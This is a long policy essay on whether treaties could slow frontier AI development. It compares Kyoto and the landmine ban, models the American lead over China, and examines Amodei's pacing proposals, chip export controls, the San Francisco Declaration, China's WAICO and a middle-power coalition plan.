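The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012. China, India and other developing countries joined without limits. The US Senate had objected to any such arrangement by 95 votes to none in July 1997, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. Fehl and Thimm put the American share of global emissions that year at 39 percent, which looks too high, as the American share of carbon dioxide emissions was closer to a quarter.

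The Kyoto Protocol's rule for entry into force made the American absence more damaging. At least 55 countries had to ratify, and the industrialised countries among them had to account for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent, which left at most 63.9 percent. Any other industrialised country with a share above 8.9 percent could therefore block the protocol by itself, and only Russia, with 17.4 percent, had a share that large.

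Russia used this position to bargain. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and Putin said the deal would help Kyoto's prospects. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it. European diplomats had spent much of that time persuading other countries not to abandon the protocol as the United States had.

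The countries that accepted limits and stayed in the protocol met their targets, but some did so easily. Industry in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990, which cut emissions before the protocol existed. In a 2012 study, the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated the treaty's effect by comparing countries with and without Kyoto limits. Countries that would have cut emissions anyway may have been more willing to accept limits, which could make the treaty look more effective than it was. The economists corrected for this using data on which countries had joined the International Criminal Court. Countries that join one international treaty tend to join others, but joining the court should not affect emissions directly.

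"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" estimated that Kyoto limits reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent. But the emissions from making what the country consumed did not fall, because it imported more from countries without limits, a shift economists call carbon leakage. On these estimates, the protocol moved emissions between countries without lowering the global total. The exact amount of leakage is uncertain because Chinese exports were growing quickly in the same years for other reasons.

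Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. When the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal in December 2011, he said Kyoto could not work without covering the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Leaving also spared Canada from buying emission credits that Kent priced at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The government might have left anyway, but the decision was much easier to defend because the United States, Canada's largest trading partner, had no limits under the treaty.

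Kyoto influenced outsiders more through markets. Companies in countries with limits could pay for projects that cut emissions in developing countries and count the reductions towards their own obligations. China hosted more of these projects than any other country, so it gained an interest in the system before it had any limit of its own. Partly to meet its Kyoto target, the European Union also started a carbon market, which gave companies a reason to invest in cleaner energy.

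Fehl and Thimm describe how business attitudes had changed by 2017, when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, Kyoto's successor. In 2001, European energy lobbyists had feared that American competitors would gain an advantage. In 2017, leading American energy companies urged Trump to stay in the agreement, and the other major emitters quickly reaffirmed their membership. Kyoto was only partly responsible for this change, because national subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere did much to make clean energy cheaper.

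The protocol's supporters had also hoped that a later American president would return to the negotiations. Obama did, and he helped conclude the Paris Agreement in 2015. To bring the United States in, the other governments accepted weaker terms, under which each country sets its own target. Trump still withdrew the country from the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

### Did non-parties comply only where it was cheap?

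Sceptics think that outsiders followed these treaties only where doing so required little sacrifice. Varda and Popadić (2025), in *Do Wishes Matter?*, argue that national security limits how far a norm can spread. A state may accept some loss of military power for humanitarian or diplomatic reasons, but it will reject a rule that it believes would endanger it. They therefore propose banning only mines without a self-destruct mechanism, which they think the great powers could accept. Rutherford is more sympathetic to the treaty but also observes that most states that sign such bans "give up nothing they need to defend themselves".

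American conduct fits this view well. The United States insisted on an exception for Korea, where its commanders thought mines mattered most, and resumed exporting them when Ukraine needed them. Finland's record is more mixed. It has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and had planned its defence partly around mines, yet it joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. Its government accepted a real military disadvantage when the danger seemed distant, but no longer did after Russia invaded Ukraine.

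Bower would reply that if a ban makes a weapon shameful, using it does a government more political damage, and its armed forces have more reason to look for substitutes. The 2014 American policy included a study of alternatives to mines. This argument explains why the mine ban had some effect even on states that never joined, but it does not show that shame could outweigh a large military advantage.

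Campaigners inspired by the landmine treaty helped bring about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments adopted in 2017 and which took effect in 2021. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations. Fehl and Thimm thought the landmine treaty's success was unlikely to carry over to weapons of greater strategic value, and so far they have been right, since no nuclear power has given up a warhead because of the treaty.

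### Which routes could reach a frontier AI power

Governments value frontier AI more like nuclear weapons than like mines, and companies also earn money from it, so stigma is unlikely to stop the United States or China from training better models. The mine ban was also easy to understand, and campaigners could support it with photographs of injured children. A cap of 10²⁴ floating-point operations on training runs is hard to explain, and a run that exceeds it may have no visible victims.

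Stigma could work better against particular uses of AI. The United States and China have already agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, so they would have to do little more to comply with a treaty that condemned such control. People might also turn against superintelligence if they came to see it as a danger to everyone. That would matter more in the United States, where voters can remove a government, than in China.

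But disapproval only works on conduct that others can see. Rutherford points out that the mine ban could work with almost no verification, because breaking it would not fundamentally threaten another country's security. A secret project to build superintelligence might pose such a threat, so the parties to an AI halt could not rely on a frontier power's concern for its reputation.

Countries can use access to their markets to influence foreign companies without the consent of those companies' governments. If enough countries required the same safety tests, an American or Chinese developer that wanted to sell there might find it simpler to run the tests on every model. This would work less well for models that a company uses only internally or sells only to its own country's armed forces.

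A cap on training could cause the same kind of leakage as Kyoto, and probably more. Factories take years to move and their goods have to cross borders, but an AI company could rent computing power in a country outside the treaty, train its model there and sell access over the internet to customers in the treaty countries. The parties would lose the developers but still use, and pay for, the models that the treaty was meant to prevent. They could avoid this only by also restricting the use of foreign models, which their own businesses would resist.

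An AI treaty that binds American allies may influence the United States more than the mine ban did. American forces could do without storing mines in Norway, but American chip designers depend on suppliers in Europe and East Asia. If a treaty forbade its parties to assist prohibited training, a strict reading would require them to stop their companies from supplying such training. China already faces export controls on many of the same products, so this duty would mainly widen those controls and make them harder to reverse. But allies can interpret their duties loosely, as Germany and Japan did with American mines, and they would have good reason to after seeing how the United States treated the judges in The Hague.

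All these routes are slow compared with AI development. Fourteen years passed between Bush's rejection of Kyoto and the Paris Agreement, while the United States leads China in AI by a matter of months. A frontier power outside a treaty might still copy rules that require little sacrifice, such as reporting incidents or testing models before release. A halt would require it to give up something it values far more than the United States ever valued landmines, and none of these treaties led a non-party to do that.

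## An agreement that only one of the two joins

If the United States joined an AI agreement without China, the agreement would cover the world's most capable models but leave out a competitor about seven months behind. The United States could slow down for a while and still be ahead. If China joined without the United States, slowing down would put it further behind a leader the agreement didn't cover.

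### How much time the American lead buys

Suppose that American and Chinese developers now improve their models at the same pace, as the fairly stable gap since 2023 suggests. Let L be the American lead in months. Let s be the pace of American developers once they slow down, and f the pace of Chinese developers, both as fractions of today's pace. Each month the lead shrinks by f − s, so China draws level after T months:

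T = L / (f − s)

With a lead of 7 months, a complete American halt lasts 7 / (1 − 0) = 7 months before China draws level. At half speed, the lead lasts 7 / (1 − 0.5) = 14 months. If the United States and its allies also deny China enough chips to hold it to 70 percent of its present pace, the lead lasts 7 / (0.7 − 0.5) = 35 months. Most estimates of the lead in 2026 run from four to nine months, which changes the results a good deal:

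| What happens | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 9-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American developers halt | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| They halt, and China is at 70 percent of its pace | 6 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| They go at half speed | 8 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| They go at half speed, and China is at 70 percent | 20 months | 35 months | 45 months |

A partial slowdown delays American progress no more than a halt does. A seven-month halt and fourteen months at half speed both set it back by seven months. Safety researchers get twice as long in the second case, but the models they are studying keep improving. The United States can get more than seven months of delay only by slowing China too. If that let it spend thirty-five months at half speed, for example, the delay would be seventeen and a half months.

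The 35-month figure is very sensitive to the assumed Chinese pace because it comes from dividing by a small difference. If Chinese developers kept 80 percent of their pace instead of 70, the figure would fall to 23 months, and at 60 percent it would rise to 70. A government would also want to speed up again before China drew level. If it kept two months of lead in reserve, the 7, 14 and 35 months would become 5, 10 and 25.

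The formula also treats China's pace as fixed, but several things could change it. One is copying, since Chinese companies could keep training their models on the output of American ones as long as American companies sold access. If this raised China's pace to 120 percent of today's, a leader at half speed would lose its lead in 10 months instead of 14. But copying mainly helps a developer reach the level of the model it copies. Once Chinese developers had caught up, they would have to find further improvements themselves, and they might slow down.

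Theft would be worse, because if someone stole the weights of the best American model, the United States would lose its lead in models in a day, although it would still have far more chips to run and improve them on. Published methods help both countries, so American researchers who released a more efficient way to train models would speed up China while their own laboratories held back. An agreement could restrict such papers, but some of the safety research that other countries need to see also makes models more capable.

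The Chinese government's response is the hardest part to predict. It might see an American slowdown as a chance to take the lead and put more money into its laboratories, or it might conclude that the Americans were truly frightened of something and become more cautious itself. No leading AI country has ever slowed down on purpose, so there is no evidence on which is more likely.

### Amodei's plan

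Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the United States to use some of its lead in this way. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. It proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

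The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines American legislation for the second step, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of frontier AI development. The speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better successor. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

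A lead of seven months, or about 213 days, is long enough for a few such waits. Two waits of 90 days, or three of 60, would take 180 days. A four-month lead would allow one wait of 90 days, or two of 60 with hardly a day to spare. These sums assume that all progress stops during a wait, so they overstate how much of the lead would be lost. Researchers could carry on with older models and their own ideas. If a wait only halved the pace, 90 days would use up 45 days of lead, and four waits would fit into seven months. Each wait would use up more of the lead as AI took over more of the research, because people would have less work to carry on with.

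Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version of the wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). A company that slows down alone reduces its own lead over OpenAI and Google, while the country's lead over China hardly changes. That may be why Anthropic's voluntary wait is so much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to require.

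The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. That would be a serious delay, but if work really stopped, it would also be longer than the American lead. An agreement without China can't both provide a long enough delay for Häggström and keep the United States ahead, unless something slows China down.

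Amodei opposes a general pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too large to give up, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if that last belief changed. The concern about authoritarian states is a good argument against an open-ended American pause, because China would be ahead after about seven months. It is a weaker argument against a short pause, because pausing for three months would use up no more of the lead than working at half speed for six.

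People disagree about how much the lead matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". A small advantage in models would not obviously lead to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. If Bauschard is right, the United States could let its lead disappear, or even fall slightly behind, without disaster. But if a few months' lead in AI that improves itself could become permanent, even one 90-day wait would be risky. Nobody knows which is true, and people's views on this question probably explain more of the disagreement over pacing than their views on safety do.

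The plan has few supporters in Washington so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes little enthusiasm for it outside Anthropic. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, by which he means writing rules that suit itself. The charge has some merit, because audits and resident evaluators cost a large company proportionately less than a small one. The waits, however, would fall on whichever companies trained the strongest models, including Anthropic. Congress could meet much of the objection by applying the rules only to frontier developers and having a public body choose the evaluators.

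Sacks's objection also bears on a treaty, because the legislation would give the United States the legal power to make its companies slow down, which it would need before it could promise other countries that it would do so. Evaluators already working inside the laboratories could report to treaty partners as well as to Washington. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh notes in a second instalment, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), but Trump could still veto a bill.

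### Whether chip denial can hold China back

The 35-month case depends on slowing China, mainly by limiting its access to chips. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. Beijing now also discourages imports to protect its own chipmakers, and Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they are allowed to buy.

The November 2026 restrictions also cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but enforcing them depends on the companies that run the overseas data centres. An operator has to find out who will actually use the chips, because a Chinese developer can rent through a subsidiary or a middleman. A treaty could help by requiring every party to make its operators check, which would be harder to evade than an American rule that other governments merely tolerate.

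Domestic production is the larger long-term problem. If China's self-sufficiency in AI chips kept growing by a little over six percentage points a year, as it did from 2020 to 2025, it would reach around 60 percent by the end of 2028. That figure is a share of sales and doesn't measure how good the chips are for training, but an embargo at that point would cut off much less of China's supply.

The record gives little reason to expect that China can be held to 70 percent of its pace. Controls were in force throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025. If Chinese developers had advanced at 70 percent of the American pace in those three years, the gap would have widened by almost 11 months, but most 2026 estimates put the entire gap at four to nine months. China's present pace already reflects the existing controls, so slowing it further would require new controls or making the existing ones more effective.

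Denying chips to Chinese companies might slow them more in future, for two reasons. They have made up for their shortage of chips partly by copying American models, and they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. Training also keeps getting more expensive, so a shortage that was bearable in 2024 may not be in 2027. On balance, assuming that Chinese companies would move at 80 or 90 percent of their present pace seems easier to defend than assuming 70. If American developers went at half speed, a 7-month lead would then last 18 to 23 months, a useful gain over the 14 months it would last if Chinese companies didn't slow down.

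### The San Francisco Declaration

In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, an agreement to protect AI supply chains. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative for countries with a role in the AI industry. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the initiative includes 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean writes that critics have called it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and have asked why it excludes Canada and Mexico.

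In *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, the South Korean journalist 박 (2026) relays a Financial Times report that names eight of the nine partners: South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel, the United Kingdom, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The partners promise to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that could give hostile actors a large military or intelligence advantage if stolen, illegally transferred or acquired. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also stresses that the signatories treat this protection as a shared task.

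The declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). For now, it is a forum where governments could agree on controls. The partners already include countries that make memory chips and materials, and two Gulf states that are building large data centres. All advanced chips depend on the Netherlands and Taiwan, but neither is among the eight partners named. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign a week later. On 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still counted nine partners.

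To support a treaty, the declaration would need at least a shared list of restricted goods and shared checks on who rents computing power. Its emphasis on theft is also useful, because the theft of a model is the quickest way for the United States to lose its lead.

The declaration places no obligations on American developers. Allies who give up sales to China get a more secure supply chain, but no assurance that American companies will be careful with the lead that those lost sales protect. A treaty could add that assurance if Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands agreed to strict controls on condition that American companies accept waits and outside inspection. Each side would gain something it can't get alone, since the United States can't deny China chips without its allies and the allies have no other way to influence American laboratories.

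### Does denial push China towards an agreement or away from one?

Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its chip controls. On this view, the controls help the negotiations, because a government has more reason to settle a race it can't win and because they give Washington something to offer. China would have less to gain from a deal if it already had all the chips it wanted.

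Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has disagreed with Amodei all year, as Parekh describes. Huang, whose company would profit from the sales, has long argued that exports keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while embargoes create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. China has become more self-sufficient since 2020, which is consistent with his argument, although Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before the controls began.

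Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) gives a Chinese view of the controls, calling the pact an "exclusive small circle" that blockades the supply chain in the name of security. A government that believes this will be just as suspicious of an American proposal to cap training. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A country that expects to fall permanently behind may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

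Recent events don't strongly support either side. The United States signed the declaration and tightened its chip rules just before the November meeting in Shenzhen, and Xi still met Trump there, so denying China chips has not stopped the two governments from talking. But they agreed to nothing that would have been a major sacrifice for China, whereas a cap on training would be one.

Much of the dispute is about whether the controls would end if China joined. Denying China chips makes joining more attractive only if the denial hurts China more outside the agreement than inside it. The present controls would apply either way, so they give China no reason to join. A treaty could make them conditional by setting out in advance which chips a country may buy once it accepts inspections of its data centres. The MIRI draft applies the same principle by denying chips only to non-parties. Chinese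 leaders would still have to believe that a later American president would honour the terms, and they might well not, since the United States has withdrawn from other agreements. The offer will also lose value each year as Chinese chip factories improve, which is a reason to make it soon.

### China inside and the United States outside

China is already 7 months behind the United States. If it went to half speed while American developers carried on as before, the gap would grow to 13 months within a year, and if it halted, to 19. The most capable models would still come out on the same dates and under the same American rules. A treaty that bound only China would therefore barely delay superintelligence, unless competition with China is what drives American developers. Some American companies do cite that competition as a reason to hurry, but they also compete fiercely with each other, so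 they would probably not slow down much.

Chinese leaders are therefore unlikely to accept a cap on training while the United States stays outside, but they might promise not to let AI develop its successors without people in charge. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a Chinese vision of AI governance opposed to systems that train themselves beyond human control, although in practice "human control" means control by Communist Party bodies. The promise would fit that vision, and it resembles Amodei's speed limit. China would give up less with this promise than with a cap, at least until automated AI development became the main source of progress.

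### Limits on open-weight models

China could help other countries most by changing how its companies publish models. No government can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, and Chatham House cites a count of nearly one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If China agreed to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, and to hold back the weights of any that failed, people in every country would be somewhat safer, whether or not their governments joined.

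Beijing has been considering limits for its own reasons. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models and imposing harsher penalties for stealing AI technology. American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had added to the officials' concern about security. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported the same month that analysts thought the rules might change soon.

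Nine days later, in a speech in Shanghai, Xi called on countries to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the second of Xi's four points was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese policymakers regularly call for development and security together without saying which comes first. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them, although some observers took Xi's call as a decision in favour of open weights.

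By October, China had at least begun to set up controls on its AI technology. The government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models, AI agents and computing clusters. Days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for publishing models openly and licensing them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) explains that the controls would cover transfers of the technology itself, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid connections.

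An international agreement could add a safety test to this registration system. It could require developers to offer the riskiest models as online services, where they keep control over use, instead of as downloads. This would remove much of the danger without closing foreign markets. The proposed controls alone would not do this, because they are meant to protect Chinese technology, so a model could be approved for export and still help a criminal. If a company may publish weights inside China, someone will copy them abroad within hours, so a useful limit would have to apply there too.

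Open weights have made Chinese models popular, and Chatham House expects restrictions on them to reduce the models' appeal. But open weights also leave developers with little to charge for, as the economist Alicia García Herrero argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Central European research institute. When anyone can run a model, nobody can charge a premium for it for long, and listed Chinese AI companies have been poor investments despite their technical success. Some of these companies might welcome a rule that required all their competitors to stop giving away their best models.

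American companies could fill part of the gap. Nvidia has released an open-weight model, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for lower American barriers to open-source AI. With the United States outside the agreement, they would be free to publish the kinds of models that Chinese companies held back. But the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed. While they do, Chinese limits would lengthen the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when anyone can download a model that has it. That time is now only about four months, and a few more months would let companies fix many of the software flaws that new models can find.

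### Standards, incident reports and American opinion

Technical standards would be easier for China to accept than limits on release, because they can help Chinese exports. The parties could agree how to test a model for dangerous abilities, how to label AI-generated content and how to record what an AI agent has done. An American company that sold in those countries would have to meet the same standards. The benefit depends on how strict the standards are. Research cited by Veronika Blablová of CEIAS found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones, so China's developers have room to improve.

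Chinese developers could also report serious incidents to all the parties. Other countries have no right to information shared through the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. Under a wider duty to report, Brazil or Indonesia would learn when a Chinese model running on its servers had a dangerous flaw, but not when an American model did. American models are more capable and may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

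The largest possible gain is political. The usual American argument against slowing down is that China would not slow down. Amodei makes a version of this argument, and Bauschard, who disagrees with him on much else, accepts it. If China bound itself first, American supporters of a treaty would have an answer when they made their case to Congress, where some members already want to ban superintelligence outright.

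That answer would persuade few sceptics if it rested on promises alone. A country that is behind loses little by calling for restraint, so American officials would suspect China of trying to slow the United States while catching up in secret. China would have to make a sacrifice that outsiders could see. It could let foreign inspectors into a few of its largest data centres, or hold back the weights of a model that would have sold well abroad and let foreign testers confirm why. Even then, American politicians could take Chinese restraint as proof that the chip controls were working and that the United States should press harder.

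### The World AI Cooperation Organization

If China joins an agreement without the United States, the most likely setting is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and founded. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that in November the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the treaty, making China the first country to do so. By then WAICO had 38 founding members and was still preparing to begin full operations, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

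Of the first 37 members on SESEC's list, 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran, Vietnam, Brazil and South Africa. By a Chinese estimate, the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Apart from China, none builds frontier models or makes the most advanced chips. None of the partners named in the San Francisco Declaration is a member.

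A Council of the members takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups and subsidiary bodies. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organisation as independent and says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its first priority is to help developing countries build up their own AI, and it is also meant to match suppliers with customers and support the United Nations. India's World also lists technical standards, interoperability and open-source projects among the organisation's tasks.

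With these powers, the Council could achieve some of what an agreement with China could. It could create a working group on incident reports or a body that tests models, and invite the United States and its allies as observers. It has no stated power to inspect a data centre, limit a training run or punish a member. Those powers would require a new treaty or an amendment to this one.

Members would also have reason to oppose strict limits on open weights. Most of them joined to get more access to AI, and cheap models that they can download and adapt are a large part of what China has to offer. China could compensate them by providing online access to the restricted models or by hosting the models in data centres that the members control. It has already promised about 5,000 training places for developing countries through regional cooperation centres, according to Chatham House.

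Many Western observers suspect that the organisation's real purpose is to spread Chinese influence. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that China is building parallel institutions to normalise its own approach, including state control of information. The organisation can gradually change what countries regard as good practice by training officials, convening governments and writing standards, without having to replace existing bodies. Its members can then argue for the same ideas at the United Nations. Caster sees Serbia's membership as a warning to Europe.

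Blablová is less alarmed, because she thinks WAICO mostly combines work that China was already doing with individual countries, and that Chinese norms may spread more through cheap models and equipment than through documents. She adds that if the organisation led to stricter safety testing of Chinese models, AI would be safer wherever people use them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and gave a different defence in Shanghai the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies."

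The suspicion is probably justified, but WAICO might still be useful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also served the interests of the powers that wrote it, and other countries joined because it served theirs too. A better test is whether WAICO ever requires Chinese developers to do something they would rather not do. So far it has mainly promised to distribute AI, and nothing in its priorities would restrict a Chinese company.

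American policy may make that test harder to carry out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported in August on a draft American letter to the 35 countries that had signed up to Pax Silica or a related statement on AI opportunity. The letter warned them that they could not also join China's framework. If Washington holds to this, the countries best able to press for strict testing, such as Japan and Britain, will stay out of WAICO, and China will write its standards with governments that depend on Chinese technology.

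## An agreement of middle powers without either

Middle powers could write an agreement without waiting for a frontier power to join, and use their markets, their trade and their place in the chip supply chain to put pressure on both Washington and Beijing. The fullest plan for this appeared in 2025 as a sequel to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which predicts how countries would behave without coordination to prevent dangerous AI. The earlier paper argues that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow, so a country with no frontier developer could not catch up and could not make the leader stop by acting alone.

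Many middle powers would then fall back on what the plan calls the "Vassal's Wager". They would ally with one superpower and hope that it would still respect their sovereignty after winning. The wager fails if the winner loses control of its superintelligence. The plan concludes that most middle powers would do better to act together to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

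### How the plan would work

For its rules on AI development, the plan suggests something like articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which limit training and research and put large groups of chips under monitoring. It does not require the United States and China to take part at the start, and adds a way of pressing other countries to accept the rules:

1. Governments sign, but the agreement takes effect only once its members have at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population.
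2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
3. Members agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members impose them together.
4. As the group grows, staying outside costs more. Eventually one superpower joins because that would badly weaken the other, and the last holdout faces the rest of the world alone.

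If all this failed, the plan would let members treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent armed attack and use force in self-defence.

The threshold lets governments show one another that they are willing to act without first having to antagonise a superpower. The penalties are fixed in advance so that outsiders know which steps will bring a response, and so that a superpower that wants to retaliate faces the whole group instead of whichever member acted first.

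Members would also have to detect when someone crossed a red line. If neither superpower admitted inspectors, members would depend on chip sales records, satellite images, leaks and whatever developers told regulators. A large data centre is hard to hide, but nobody can see from outside what its chips are computing, so forbidden research could continue for months before the penalties began.

The last step depends heavily on which superpower joins first. China has more to gain, because membership would give it access to Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers while the United States lost them. But Taiwan would then be enforcing an embargo against the country it relies on for defence, in partnership with a government that claims the island. Most of the group would accept American membership much more easily, but the United States is ahead and has less reason to want it. Either government might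 still join to keep the other from joining first, if it thought the other was likely to do so. Nothing Trump or Xi said in 2026 suggests that either is worried about the other joining first.

### The population test

The threshold is modest in terms of GDP. The table uses rounded IMF and UN estimates for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
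| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 18% | 5.5% |
| EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% |
| The same group with India | 34% | 27% |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% |
| EU and India alone | 21% | 23% |

The rich democracies in the second row have a larger combined economy than the United States, which produces about 26 percent of world GDP. But they have only about 760 million people, less than half of the 1.65 billion that make up a fifth of the world's population. Adding Switzerland, Norway, New Zealand and Taiwan would add barely 45 million, so the agreement could not start without India or several other populous countries.

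India would therefore have a bargaining position much like Russia's under the Kyoto Protocol. It could ask for a great deal in return for joining. It also has other offers, and signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States in November. India stayed out of the NPT partly because it objected to a treaty that gave a few countries privileged status.

The alternatives to India are no easier. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil already belong to China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Without those three or India, the rich democracies would need six other countries, such as Nigeria, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Mexico, Egypt and the Philippines. Governments in these countries mostly want more AI at lower prices, but joining the plan would mean restricting the American and Chinese services that their people use. They would probably want money, computing power or access to approved models in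 return.

The threshold also leaves out chip production, which gives the group most of its influence over AI. Taiwan has less than 1 percent of world GDP and about 0.3 percent of world population, so the agreement could enter into force without it. Members would then be restricting chip exports without controlling the factories that make most of the chips.

### Withholding chips and machines

In theory, the plan's strongest source of leverage is the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan provide machines, factories, memory and materials that neither the United States nor China could soon replace.

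Governments have already used much of this leverage against China. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines there, but the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from staying within months of the leaders in AI. The group could go further by cutting off memory chips, older machines and repairs, and by refusing to rent Chinese companies computing power abroad.

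Almost nobody has tried the lever against the United States. The first difficulty is that American companies already own so many chips. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay published by the OECD's AI policy site, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power in October 2025 at nearly three quarters, with China at 15 percent and Europe at 5. An embargo would slow the growth of that stock but not shrink it, and better algorithms would let the same chips do more each year. American companies would also still have the memory maker Micron and the factories that TSMC and Samsung have built in the United States.

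The second difficulty is that the suppliers depend on the United States too. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source built in San Diego, and chip designers everywhere use American software. Brookings points out that Europe, Japan and South Korea rely on American processors, models and cloud services, just as the American industry relies on their equipment and materials. Japan's Noetra project is developing AI for robots and factories with investment from 44 companies and organisations. It plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would remain subject to American law.

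The United States has shown its allies that it can suddenly cut off their access to AI models. In June 2026 an export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. In The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), a State Department representative defended the restrictions as compatible with partnership. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who promotes Pax Silica, presented the cautious approach to releasing models as a way to protect "friends and partners" from attacks. Even if that was the motive, allies still lost access.

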